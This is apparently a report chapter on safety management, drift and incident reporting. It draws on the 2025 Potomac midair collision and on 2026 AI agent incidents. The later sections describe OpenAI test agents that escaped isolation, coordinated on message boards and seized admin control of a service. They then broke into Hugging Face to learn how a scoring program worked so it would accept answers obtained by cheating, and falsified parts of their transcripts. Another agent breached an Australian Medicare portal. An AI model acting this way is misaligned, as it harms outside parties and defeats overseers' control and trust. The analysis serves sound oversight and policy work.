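CISA and four allied agencies addressed both problems in guidance issued in October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*, they recommend spreading work over several suppliers, using smaller or locally run models for simple tasks, and keeping manual fallbacks. When capacity runs short, they would give cyber defence the highest priority and email drafting the lowest.

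The beta-factor model can be used to roughly estimate how much a second supplier reduces downtime. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of outages had a shared cause, such as a common cloud provider, both would be down together for about four and a half hours. Shared causes are plausible, since in the 2024 survey of British financial firms, the three most common suppliers of AI models made up 44 per cent of all those named.

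Even if a replacement model is available, it may do the job differently. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only a prompt's layout, such as its spacing and punctuation, could move one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and that layouts that suited one model often did not suit another. A new version from the same supplier can also behave differently. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent between its March and June 2023 versions. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive, but operators should still test a replacement before they need it in an emergency.

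Before an operator can switch to a second model, it needs a contract, permission to share data, instructions adapted to that model, and results from testing it on the same difficult cases. The fixed limits and the approval procedure should stay the same whichever model is running. A small model on the operator's own computers avoids most of this preparation and keeps working when the plant is isolated, but the operator has to maintain it.

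### Costs and safety benefits

This redundancy costs money. The October guidance acknowledges that reserving AI capacity for critical tasks adds to the expense. Drills take staff away from other work, and a second supplier must be tested separately. techUK suggests that buyers could share evidence from earlier assessments, which would help small operators most.

Not using AI also carries risks. A model that detects a failing generator a month early can prevent an accident as well as a repair bill. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* reports the US Department of Energy's claim that one of its projects cut the time needed to prepare energy-system data from about two months to a few hours, and detected and located cyber threats with 95 per cent accuracy. The department was judging its own project, and a utility cannot work out from the accuracy figure alone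 how many false alarms to expect.

Attackers also use AI. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an OT Cyber Coalition industry report that draws on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, warns that attackers can now find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. Small utilities have few specialists to respond to them. A June 2026 executive order told CISA to help operators such as local utilities and rural hospitals obtain defensive tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate, according to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026). But Lee (2026), who runs a company that sells monitoring for operational systems, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industry is adopting AI faster than it is learning to monitor those systems.

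A small calculation shows when the benefits outweigh the loss of skill. Let the danger without any AI be 1, and suppose AI cuts it by 30 per cent while it works. Let *u* be the share of the danger that falls in periods when the AI is unavailable, and let *b* be how many times more dangerous manual operation has become because staff are out of practice. The AI makes the service safer overall if

0.7(1 − *u*) + *bu* < 1

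If the AI is unavailable 1 per cent of the time and the danger is spread evenly, *u* is 0.01, and manual operation would have to become about 31 times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. But storms and cyberattacks can disable the AI and endanger the service at the same time. If half of all the danger falls in that same 1 per cent of the time, manual operation would only have to become 1.3 times as dangerous.

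## Organisational controls and their erosion in daily operation

*Drift* is the gradual loss of safety margin through changes that each seem reasonable at the time. For example, the staff of a waterworks can lose the ability to set a chemical dose by hand over several years while the water stays safe. A fixed limit on a pump resists drift fairly well, but controls that depend on people's habits and attention are much more vulnerable. Aviation has some of the most formal arrangements for detecting drift, but they failed in the case of a collision near Washington in January 2025, which is unusually well documented.

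### What a safety management system requires

A *safety management system* is an organisation-wide procedure for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that the decisions work. The FAA issued rules in 2015 that required American airlines to have one, and extended the requirement to aircraft manufacturers in 2024. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Washington accident, sets out the four official components: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. In practice they come down to five things:

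- Named responsibility. Senior managers commit themselves to safety goals and say who answers for what. US rules also require an airline to name the managers who may accept a risk.
- Hazard reporting. Staff report dangers and their own mistakes, and the organisation promises not to punish honest errors. The promise does not cover gross negligence or deliberate falsification.
- Review of changes. Before introducing a new procedure or system, the organisation looks for the hazards it could bring.
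- Audit. Inspections and operating data show whether existing controls still work.
- Authority to stop work. This is not one of the official components, but the others achieve little without it. A captain can refuse to fly, and a controller can tell a helicopter to wait.

The three organisations in the Washington accident had reached different stages in adopting such a system. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had an approved system. The FAA's air traffic arm had one under internal orders. The US Army, which the airline rules do not cover, had ordered its first official system in August 2024 and given its units until the end of 2030 to comply.

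### How practice moves towards the edge

Rasmussen explained drift in the 1997 paper where he also analysed the Zeebrugge ferry. He pictured daily work as movement within a space with three edges. The company loses too much money beyond the first edge, staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and an accident happens beyond the third. Managers push practice away from the first edge by asking for lower costs, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures drive practice towards the third edge. People feel cost and workload every day but may never have seen an accident.

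Layers of protection make the limit of safe operation harder to see. When one layer weakens, another usually catches the problem, so nobody notices the weakness. Rasmussen concluded that defence in depth tends to degenerate wherever the pressure to save money dominates. The safety of one person's shortcut then depends on whether someone elsewhere is also taking one.

Accident figures show such an increase in risk very late, as they do with rare faults that affect a whole fleet of driverless taxis. If the expected rate of collisions at an airport rose from one every 100 years to one every ten, the next five years would still probably pass without a collision.

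Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could prevent safe practice from eroding, because the pressures that erode it continue after a campaign ends. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible to the people working near it and to teach them how to recover. But his model provides no way to measure how close they are to that limit, and after an accident an investigator can interpret almost any earlier saving as drift towards it.

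### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

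The helicopter crew were on a check flight with night-vision goggles, heading south along the river on Route 4, a charted helicopter route. The jet was approaching from the south to land on runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to take runway 33 instead. This change took the jet across the river at low altitude, over Route 4. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet when it was about 6.5 nautical miles away, one of several sets of lights in the dark. The instructor pilot said he had it in sight and asked for *visual separation*, in which a pilot takes responsibility for seeing another aircraft and keeping clear of it. The NTSB concluded that he had probably identified the wrong aircraft.

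Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. One of the pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during this instruction, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor pilot again said he had the jet in sight. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the 200-foot limit for helicopters.

Much of the equipment had worked as specified. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, but only because several permitted errors added up. The jet's collision warning system alerted its crew to traffic about 20 seconds before impact. The system is designed not to tell the crew of a descending aircraft to climb or level off below 900 feet.

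Even the altitude limit offered little protection. A helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33, and even closer if the helicopter flew further out over the water.

### Safeguards that had weakened

The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the route first among the causes. FAA regional directors were responsible for reviewing helicopter route charts every year, but the agency could not produce a record of any review for Washington.

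After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group and, by their own account, proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the approach to runway 33. Members recalled no formal reply, and one remembered hearing that security or the continuity of government required the route. Investigators found no documents about the proposal or any response to it. In 2022 the group suggested marking three danger spots on the helicopter chart, one in the area where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's chart office accepted the group's noise-related boundary changes but rejected the danger spots because its specification reserved the term "hotspots" for places on the ground.

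Controllers meanwhile had more traffic to handle. The regional radar facility routinely sent them arrivals closer together than they had requested. They made room by moving some jets to runway 33 and relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid the jets. One manager described this to investigators as "making it work". Each adjustment solved an immediate problem, as Rasmussen's account would predict, but together they left jets descending across a helicopter route with little more than the pilots' eyesight to keep the aircraft apart.

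The tower could assign helicopters their own controller or have one controller handle both helicopters and jets. Until 2023, the supervisor had to log the time and reason for combining the two jobs. A revision of the tower's procedures removed that requirement, and the NTSB thinks this probably made it normal to combine the jobs without properly considering the risk. On the night of the accident, one controller did both jobs, although enough staff were present to separate them.

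The Army had safeguards that it did not fund or use. The Defense Department required flight-data monitoring programmes, but an Army official told investigators that this was an "unfunded requirement". Pilots in the brigade had filed no formal hazard reports in the year before the collision. The battalion's safety officer spent about three-quarters of his time on ground safety and occupational health. In November 2024, two months before the collision, an inspection rated the battalion's safety management 94 per cent compliant.

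### What the warning data contained

Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these encounters, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In the 13 months before the accident, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once, according to radar data.

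These figures overstate the number of narrow escapes, because many of the pilots may have been watching the other aircraft and keeping clear as intended. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated FAA tool also flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport for people to review. The reviewers classified none as a near mid-air collision, and the NTSB found that they had concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule.

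Collision warning systems near the airport instructed crews to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The lower rate looked reassuring, but it excluded the area where jets crossed Route 4 because the systems do not issue those instructions at low altitude. The FAA's national monitoring combined all the traffic at each airport and did not identify Washington as unusual. Helicopter operators were rarely told when they had set off a warning in an airliner, although one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

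| Who | What they had | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| FAA regional directors | A duty to review the route every year | Moved the route, or closed it while jets were using runway 33 |
| FAA air traffic safety staff | Radar records, flagged encounters, and reports from pilots and controllers | Counted helicopter encounters separately and ordered a review of the risk |
| Tower supervisor | Enough staff, and a view of that evening's traffic | Given the helicopters their own controller |
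| Army aviation commanders | Flight data that the Army used only for maintenance | Monitored altitudes and warned pilots about altimeter errors |
| PSA Airlines | Its own pilots' reports and warnings, but not the FAA's radar analyses | Told its pilots about the helicopter routes |

The FAA had the most information and the most power to act. It removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, just over six weeks after the accident and about 12 years after the controllers first proposed moving it.

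Fear may have kept some warnings from reaching senior managers. A former quality specialist at the tower told investigators that managers often discouraged reporting because it made the tower look bad, and that she had faced retaliation for raising concerns. Other controllers said they felt comfortable reporting problems, and they had filed about 40 voluntary reports a year. At Washington, the lack of response to warnings is better documented than any reluctance to give them.

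### Whether good management is enough

Perrow held that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents whatever their managers do, partly because they need authority to be both decentralised and centralised. The people closest to the work need freedom to act, because only they can make sense of an unexpected event in a complex system. But they also need to follow central instructions exactly, because tight coupling leaves no time to discuss alternatives and one person's improvisation can endanger everyone else. Perrow thought no organisation could meet both demands.

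In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley began studying organisations that seemed to run hazardous technologies with very few serious accidents, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. On aircraft carriers they found a strict hierarchy for routine work, but at busy times decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Researchers in this tradition often tell of a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the sailor the next day.

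Perrow's supporters doubt that such cases refute him. In a 2009 article, Leveson and colleagues argued that air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, because the space between aircraft gives controllers time to correct mistakes. Few companies can afford as much training as the navy. Sagan also found alarming near-accidents in US nuclear forces, which had discipline, money and a strong reason to be careful. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the Thule radar base in Greenland. The bomber was there to help commanders distinguish a Soviet attack on the base from a communications failure. If it had crashed into the base, commanders could have lost contact with both and mistaken the accident for an attack.

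Supporters of the Berkeley researchers can reply that Perrow's theory is hard to test. If a complex plant runs for decades without a serious accident, a believer can always say the accident has yet to come. In 1984 Perrow himself argued that nuclear power had not been in use long enough to reveal its potential for serious accidents. American power reactors have since accumulated more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. The industry improved operator training after Three Mile Island, so management probably deserves some of the credit. But Perrow did not give a rate at which accidents should occur, so a long safe period cannot show whether his theory is right.

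The Washington collision fits neither high reliability theory nor normal accident theory well. The Berkeley group had studied the FAA's air traffic control as a high-reliability organisation, so the accident suggests that an organisation can lose high reliability. But the collision was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because controllers had foreseen it and proposed a workable remedy.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, partly linked the two theories in his 2000 book *Friendly Fire*. He studied a 1994 incident in which two American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. Different units had gradually adapted the rules to their own work while assuming everyone else still followed them. The differences did little harm until the units suddenly had to work closely together. In Washington, Army pilots generally believed the route's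 altitude limit kept them clear of jets, while most controllers knew it did not.

Removing the helicopter route is the kind of remedy that follows from Perrow's theory, because it eliminates the interaction and does not depend on anyone staying alert. Where an organisation cannot remove a dangerous connection, the Berkeley studies indicate roughly what training, staffing and attention it will need every year.

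### How ordinary variation combines

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the *functional resonance analysis method* (FRAM) for accidents in which nothing clearly breaks. Analysts divide the work into functions and describe each one using up to six aspects. As an illustration, the table applies these aspects to one function in the Washington tower.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example: approving visual separation |
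|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | The helicopter pilot's request |
| Output | What the function produces | Permission to keep clear of the jet by sight |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | The pilot has identified the right jet |
| Resource | What the function uses | The controller's attention |
| Control | What guides or limits the function | The rules on visual separation |
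| Time | When the function must happen | Before the two flight paths cross |

The output of one function can be an input, a resource or any other aspect of another. Analysts ask how each output varies on an ordinary day, and what happens when several vary at once. An unclear radio message, a busy controller and a helicopter above its altitude limit were all fairly common in Washington, and the rest of the system usually compensated. Hollnagel uses the term *resonance* for variations that reinforce one another, like small, well-timed pushes on a swing.

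STPA starts from instructions that would be unsafe, so FRAM is more useful when every instruction looks acceptable by itself. FRAM requires analysts to watch people at work, because written procedures leave out most of the variation in how they do it. It does not show how likely a harmful combination is.

### Coding agents inside an AI company

AI developers now let agents write and change code inside the company, sometimes including code for the systems that train and monitor AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how people could lose control of this work, meaning that they could no longer restrict, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. It models a generic developer assumed to have automated monitoring, human review of code and restrictions on what agents can do. It uses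 FRAM, STPA and a related method that checks a system's written plan for missing controllers and feedback.

Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety documents describe several actions without specifying who is responsible for them, including keeping access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting the agents, and reporting incidents. The documents name someone who may temporarily extend the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who may reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned these tasks internally. However, naming an owner would not ensure that the work gets done. The FAA had named the people responsible for reviewing Washington's helicopter routes but had no record that they had done so.

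A response can also come too late because the person who sees that an agent must be stopped first needs approval from several managers, or because the warning is waiting in a queue. Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that reviews agents' work after a session ends, so a person may approve a change before the monitoring result arrives. Under the response-time condition, a 30-minute monitoring delay may be acceptable for a change that takes days to reach users, but it is too long to prevent harm that takes one minute.

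FRAM produced the finding closest to Rasmussen's account of drift. One set of policies guides the staff, restricts the agents, determines how people review code and sets the thresholds for alerts. Over several months, managers may grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught a real problem, and leave the review rules unchanged while agents produce more and more code. Each decision is easy to defend, but the safeguards weaken together because they are all under the same pressures, including the drive for productivity, fatigue from false alerts and growing trust in the agents.

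If the same pressures double the miss rate of each of three otherwise independent safeguards, eight times as many problems get past all three, but a manager who checks only one safeguard sees only that its miss rate has doubled. Review can weaken even if nobody changes a rule. If the number of changes quadruples while total review time stays the same, reviewers who had 20 minutes for each change now have five.

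Safeguards can suddenly lose their value when a company installs a new model but keeps monitoring designed for the old one. A slower problem arises as agents write more of the company's code and tests, because people gradually come to judge later work by the agents' habits. Reviewers may also read an agent's explanation first and then only check that the code matches it.

None of this is evidence that any AI company's safeguards have weakened. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents and did not observe anyone at work, which is a particular weakness in a FRAM study. They used language models to suggest some scenarios, and expect other analysts would find different hazards. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The Washington records are much stronger evidence that safeguards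 can weaken together under pressure, but they come from a different kind of organisation.

### Measuring drift and acting on it

A safety document can stay the same while practice changes, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers track several measures over time:

- how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covers
- how long it takes from an alert to someone's action
- how many changes the agents submit, compared with the number reviewers can handle
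- how good the reviews are, based on a sample
- how many exceptions to permissions and restrictions are in force, and how old they are

Tracking the age of an exception is useful because a permission meant to last a week may still be in force a year later.

The developer has all these data and can act on them first, but its managers are under the same pressures that cause drift. The researchers therefore want a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or an outside company under contract, to see the full figures in confidence. The public would get totals or edited versions, because attackers could use the details to find where monitoring is weak. In June 2026, AI regulation did not generally require companies to disclose such operating data.

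The auditor would have to choose the figures carefully. An average delay of five minutes can hide a few delays of several hours, much as the average rate of collision warnings in Washington hid the danger on Route 4. Staff may also close alerts without investigating them if they know someone is timing them. An auditor could test reviewers by planting known faults in the code, but a small test proves little. Reviewers who catch all 20 planted faults could still be missing up to 14 per cent of such faults, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

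Someone must also be required to act on the results. The FAA has had a separate office to oversee its air traffic arm since 2004, yet the danger at Washington remained. The NTSB has now asked the Transportation Department's inspector general, who is outside the FAA, to audit the air traffic arm's safety management and publish the results. An AI developer could set limits in advance on the length of delays and the number of exceptions, and name the manager who must restrict the agents when the company exceeds either limit.

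## Reporting and investigating incidents across an industry

A company that tracks its own alerts and exceptions learns only from its own mistakes. Over the past half-century, aviation has developed three ways for one organisation to learn from another's mistakes: confidential reports that protect the people who file them, mandatory reports of serious events, and an investigator separate from the regulator. AI developers now have some reporting duties, but these leave out much of what went wrong in 2026.

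### A warning that stayed inside one airline

In October 1974, a controller cleared a United Airlines crew to begin their approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain ridge. They reported the incident to United's internal safety programme, and United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to other airlines. On 1 December, a TWA crew with a similar clearance descended too early and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people aboard.

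The NTSB found that controllers expected pilots to judge for themselves when it was safe to descend, while many pilots took such a clearance to mean that it was already safe. The FAA resolved this misunderstanding, which had nearly killed the United crew, by requiring pilots to hold their last assigned altitude until they reach a charted part of the route.

The accident also led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could punish them. Today a report like the United crew's would go to NASA analysts, who could telephone the pilots for details. They would remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the pilots as proof of filing, and alert the FAA if the danger seemed urgent. NASA can't change rules, so the FAA would still have to act.

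The FAA does not fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still record the violation.

Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1975, partly because the department's own agencies might have contributed to an accident. The board can compel people to hand over records and testify. It takes technical help from airlines and manufacturers but keeps their lawyers out of the investigation. It cannot make rules, but the department must respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

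### How well reporting works

Denmark provides some of the clearest evidence that people report more incidents when they are protected. In 2001 it made reports from aviation staff confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year after the change. The increase shows that controllers had been leaving incidents unreported, but it doesn't show that flying became safer.

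The evidence on accidents is encouraging but less direct. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person. Cockpit warning systems, engines and training also improved over the decades before and during that period, so nobody can say how much reporting contributed to this record.

NASA warns that its reports cannot show how often something happens. Suppose an airport has 100 dangerous events in one year and staff report 5 per cent of them. The next year it has 80 and staff report 10 per cent. The number of reports rises from five to eight, although the airport has become safer. Pilots also have more reason to report a mistake that a controller has probably seen, because they are more likely to need the protection that reporting gives them. Reports are useful only if someone acts on them, as the years of warnings before the Washington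 collision showed.

### What AI developers must report

The EU, California and New York have each imposed reporting duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
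| EU code of practice, a voluntary way to meet Article 55 | The same, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents: death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
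| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of establishing the incident, or of having good reason to believe it happened |

California also requires developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The AI Act separately requires incident reporting for high-risk AI systems, but the EU has postponed the main rules on those systems until at least December 2027.

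All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so an incident the developer overlooks never triggers one. The state laws also set a high threshold for reporting. In California, deception counts only if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

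### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the outside investigation.

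| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents, and an unplanned message board grows from it |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
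| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of a shared software service. They rebuild it and restart the tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and contained the intrusion, discloses it without knowing who was responsible |
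| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the breach. It stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25–29 July | OpenAI stops all work on the main model involved, then finds and shuts down one more related version |
| 29 July–16 August | Researchers working for METR, with one from Redwood Research, make three visits to OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish separate reports |

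Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI's report as an account of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. People saw an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, understood roughly what was happening and let the test continue.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen agents using one in May. They treated the outage as a security problem, so they closed the route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to clear the message board. None of this changed the models' tendency to look for a way out, and they found another within about a day of the tests restarting.

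OpenAI received the alert that led it to the cause eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. By then, agents had moved on to attack OpenAI's own research network. Each company had part of the evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. The connection was easier to recognise because Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in four days earlier, before it had finished investigating or identified the attacker.

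OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight. Faster alerts alone would not have been enough, since the June alert did reach staff. To address that problem more directly, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

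Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. It first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to an openly available model on its own computers, and recommends that other companies have one ready before an incident.

### What the outside researchers could see

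*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators worked on site for six days and took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that it would accept answers they had already obtained by cheating. OpenAI (2026) had said in its July disclosure that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would not remove the agents' motive to learn how the scoring program worked.

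OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions the researchers could examine. It excluded much of what an accident investigator would want to know: the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of its own investigation and repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the broad scope and terms of the work. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

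The investigators could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Some of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators found that it made errors and adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

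Despite these limits, access improved with each visit. OpenAI at first provided about 285 transcripts, then added a much fuller set after the researchers pointed out gaps. But the researchers acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents influenced decisions about drafting and redaction. The NTSB does not have this problem because it can investigate without a company's invitation.

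### The Medicare portal

News of an earlier incident took much longer to reach the victim. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 19 June, Australian time. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

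OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and testing runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

The breach went unreported for 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and at least 29 more to tell the government. A rule like New York's, if it had covered the breach, would have cut the reporting delay to three days but not the time OpenAI took to find the breach. A company can find incidents sooner only by looking for them as they happen, as OpenAI now says it does.

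Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company alerted the state of New South Wales to a later incident within 48 hours.

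Neither case clearly triggers the state laws. Nobody was hurt, so a report to California would depend on the deception clause. In the Hugging Face case, agents worked around OpenAI's controls and falsified small parts of their own transcripts, but lawyers could argue over whether a hacking test was "designed to elicit" that behaviour. OpenAI has signed the EU code, which would have given it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is less clear how the EU rules apply to the internal prototype that did most of the damage. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could currently choose whether to give notification.

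### Where the comparison with aviation fails

American aviation defines a near mid-air collision as an incident in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other or a pilot reports that a collision hazard existed. AI developers have not agreed on an equivalent. If every blocked attempt to reach the internet counted as a near miss, reviewers would have far too many to read. If only successful access to another company's systems counted, developers could ignore the message board of May 2026, which was one of the most useful warnings. One workable threshold would be any case in which an agent gets past a restriction its developer relied on, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The events of 26 May, 26 June (when agents gained administrator access) and 8 July would all qualify.

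Comparing events between companies is also difficult. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. Anthropic's models may behave better, or the company may run different tests or search less thoroughly. An airline's incident rate can be calculated per flight, but AI developers do not publish how often their agents work with access to tools.

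Investigators of AI incidents have one advantage over those who investigate aircraft accidents, since a transcript records far more of what an agent did than a flight recorder can capture of a pilot's thinking. But someone has to preserve the evidence. After an aircraft accident, investigators can usually test another aircraft of the same type, whereas AI developers replace models within months and may restrict access to the one involved.

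No country has a standing investigator for AI incidents comparable to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The closest American precedent was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2022. In 2024 it published a report that harshly criticized Microsoft for letting intruders into government email accounts. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The department dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

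### Proposals and objections

In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. This makes sense because each kind misses different incidents. Mandatory reports leave out incidents that the rules don't define as reportable, companies may not volunteer embarrassing events, and the public sees little of what happens inside a laboratory.

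Australia has gone furthest since the two breaches. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and promised mandatory reporting and a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations include only a request that officials consider time limits for reporting, and no start date. The review also called for qualified people to investigate serious AI incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

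A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, required by law if companies refuse. In practice, an investigator of AI incidents would need the power to make a developer preserve models and logs, to interview staff, to choose its own questions, and to publish without the developer's approval. It would also need enough computing power to read the evidence, and would need to use a different developer's models to help.

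Developers can reasonably object that such access would expose trade secrets. For this reason, OpenAI limited the outside researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' recorded reasoning. Aviation investigators also handle confidential designs, and they usually explain an accident without publishing them. The greater difficulty is probably finding staff who understand the systems and do not work for the companies.

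Security is a better reason for withholding details, because a full account of a new attack helps the next attacker. Investigators can publish the sequence of events, the missed warnings and the decisions, and give the technical details only to the companies that must make repairs. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. These summaries protect companies but may omit the details another developer would need to recognise the same problem. Australia has not published its full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

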